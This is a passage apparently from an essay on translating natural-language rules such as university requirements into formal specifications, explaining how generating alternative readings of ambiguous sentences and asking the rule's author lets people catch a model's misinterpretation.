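This works only if both readings are among the candidates. If every candidate used GPT-5's reading of "colleagues", comparing them would never raise a question about the word. A grammar could systematically supply both readings of sentences like the one about books. A solver could then describe two students who have each read a different book, and the university could say whether they have met the requirement.

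The person who answers also has to know what the rule's author intended. A programmer who formalizes someone else's rule can only report their own interpretation, which may contain the same mistake as the model's. Sometimes even the author has never considered the case. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting users skip a question rather than guess. If the author has no answer, the rule is incomplete, and someone with the authority to change it has to decide what it should require.
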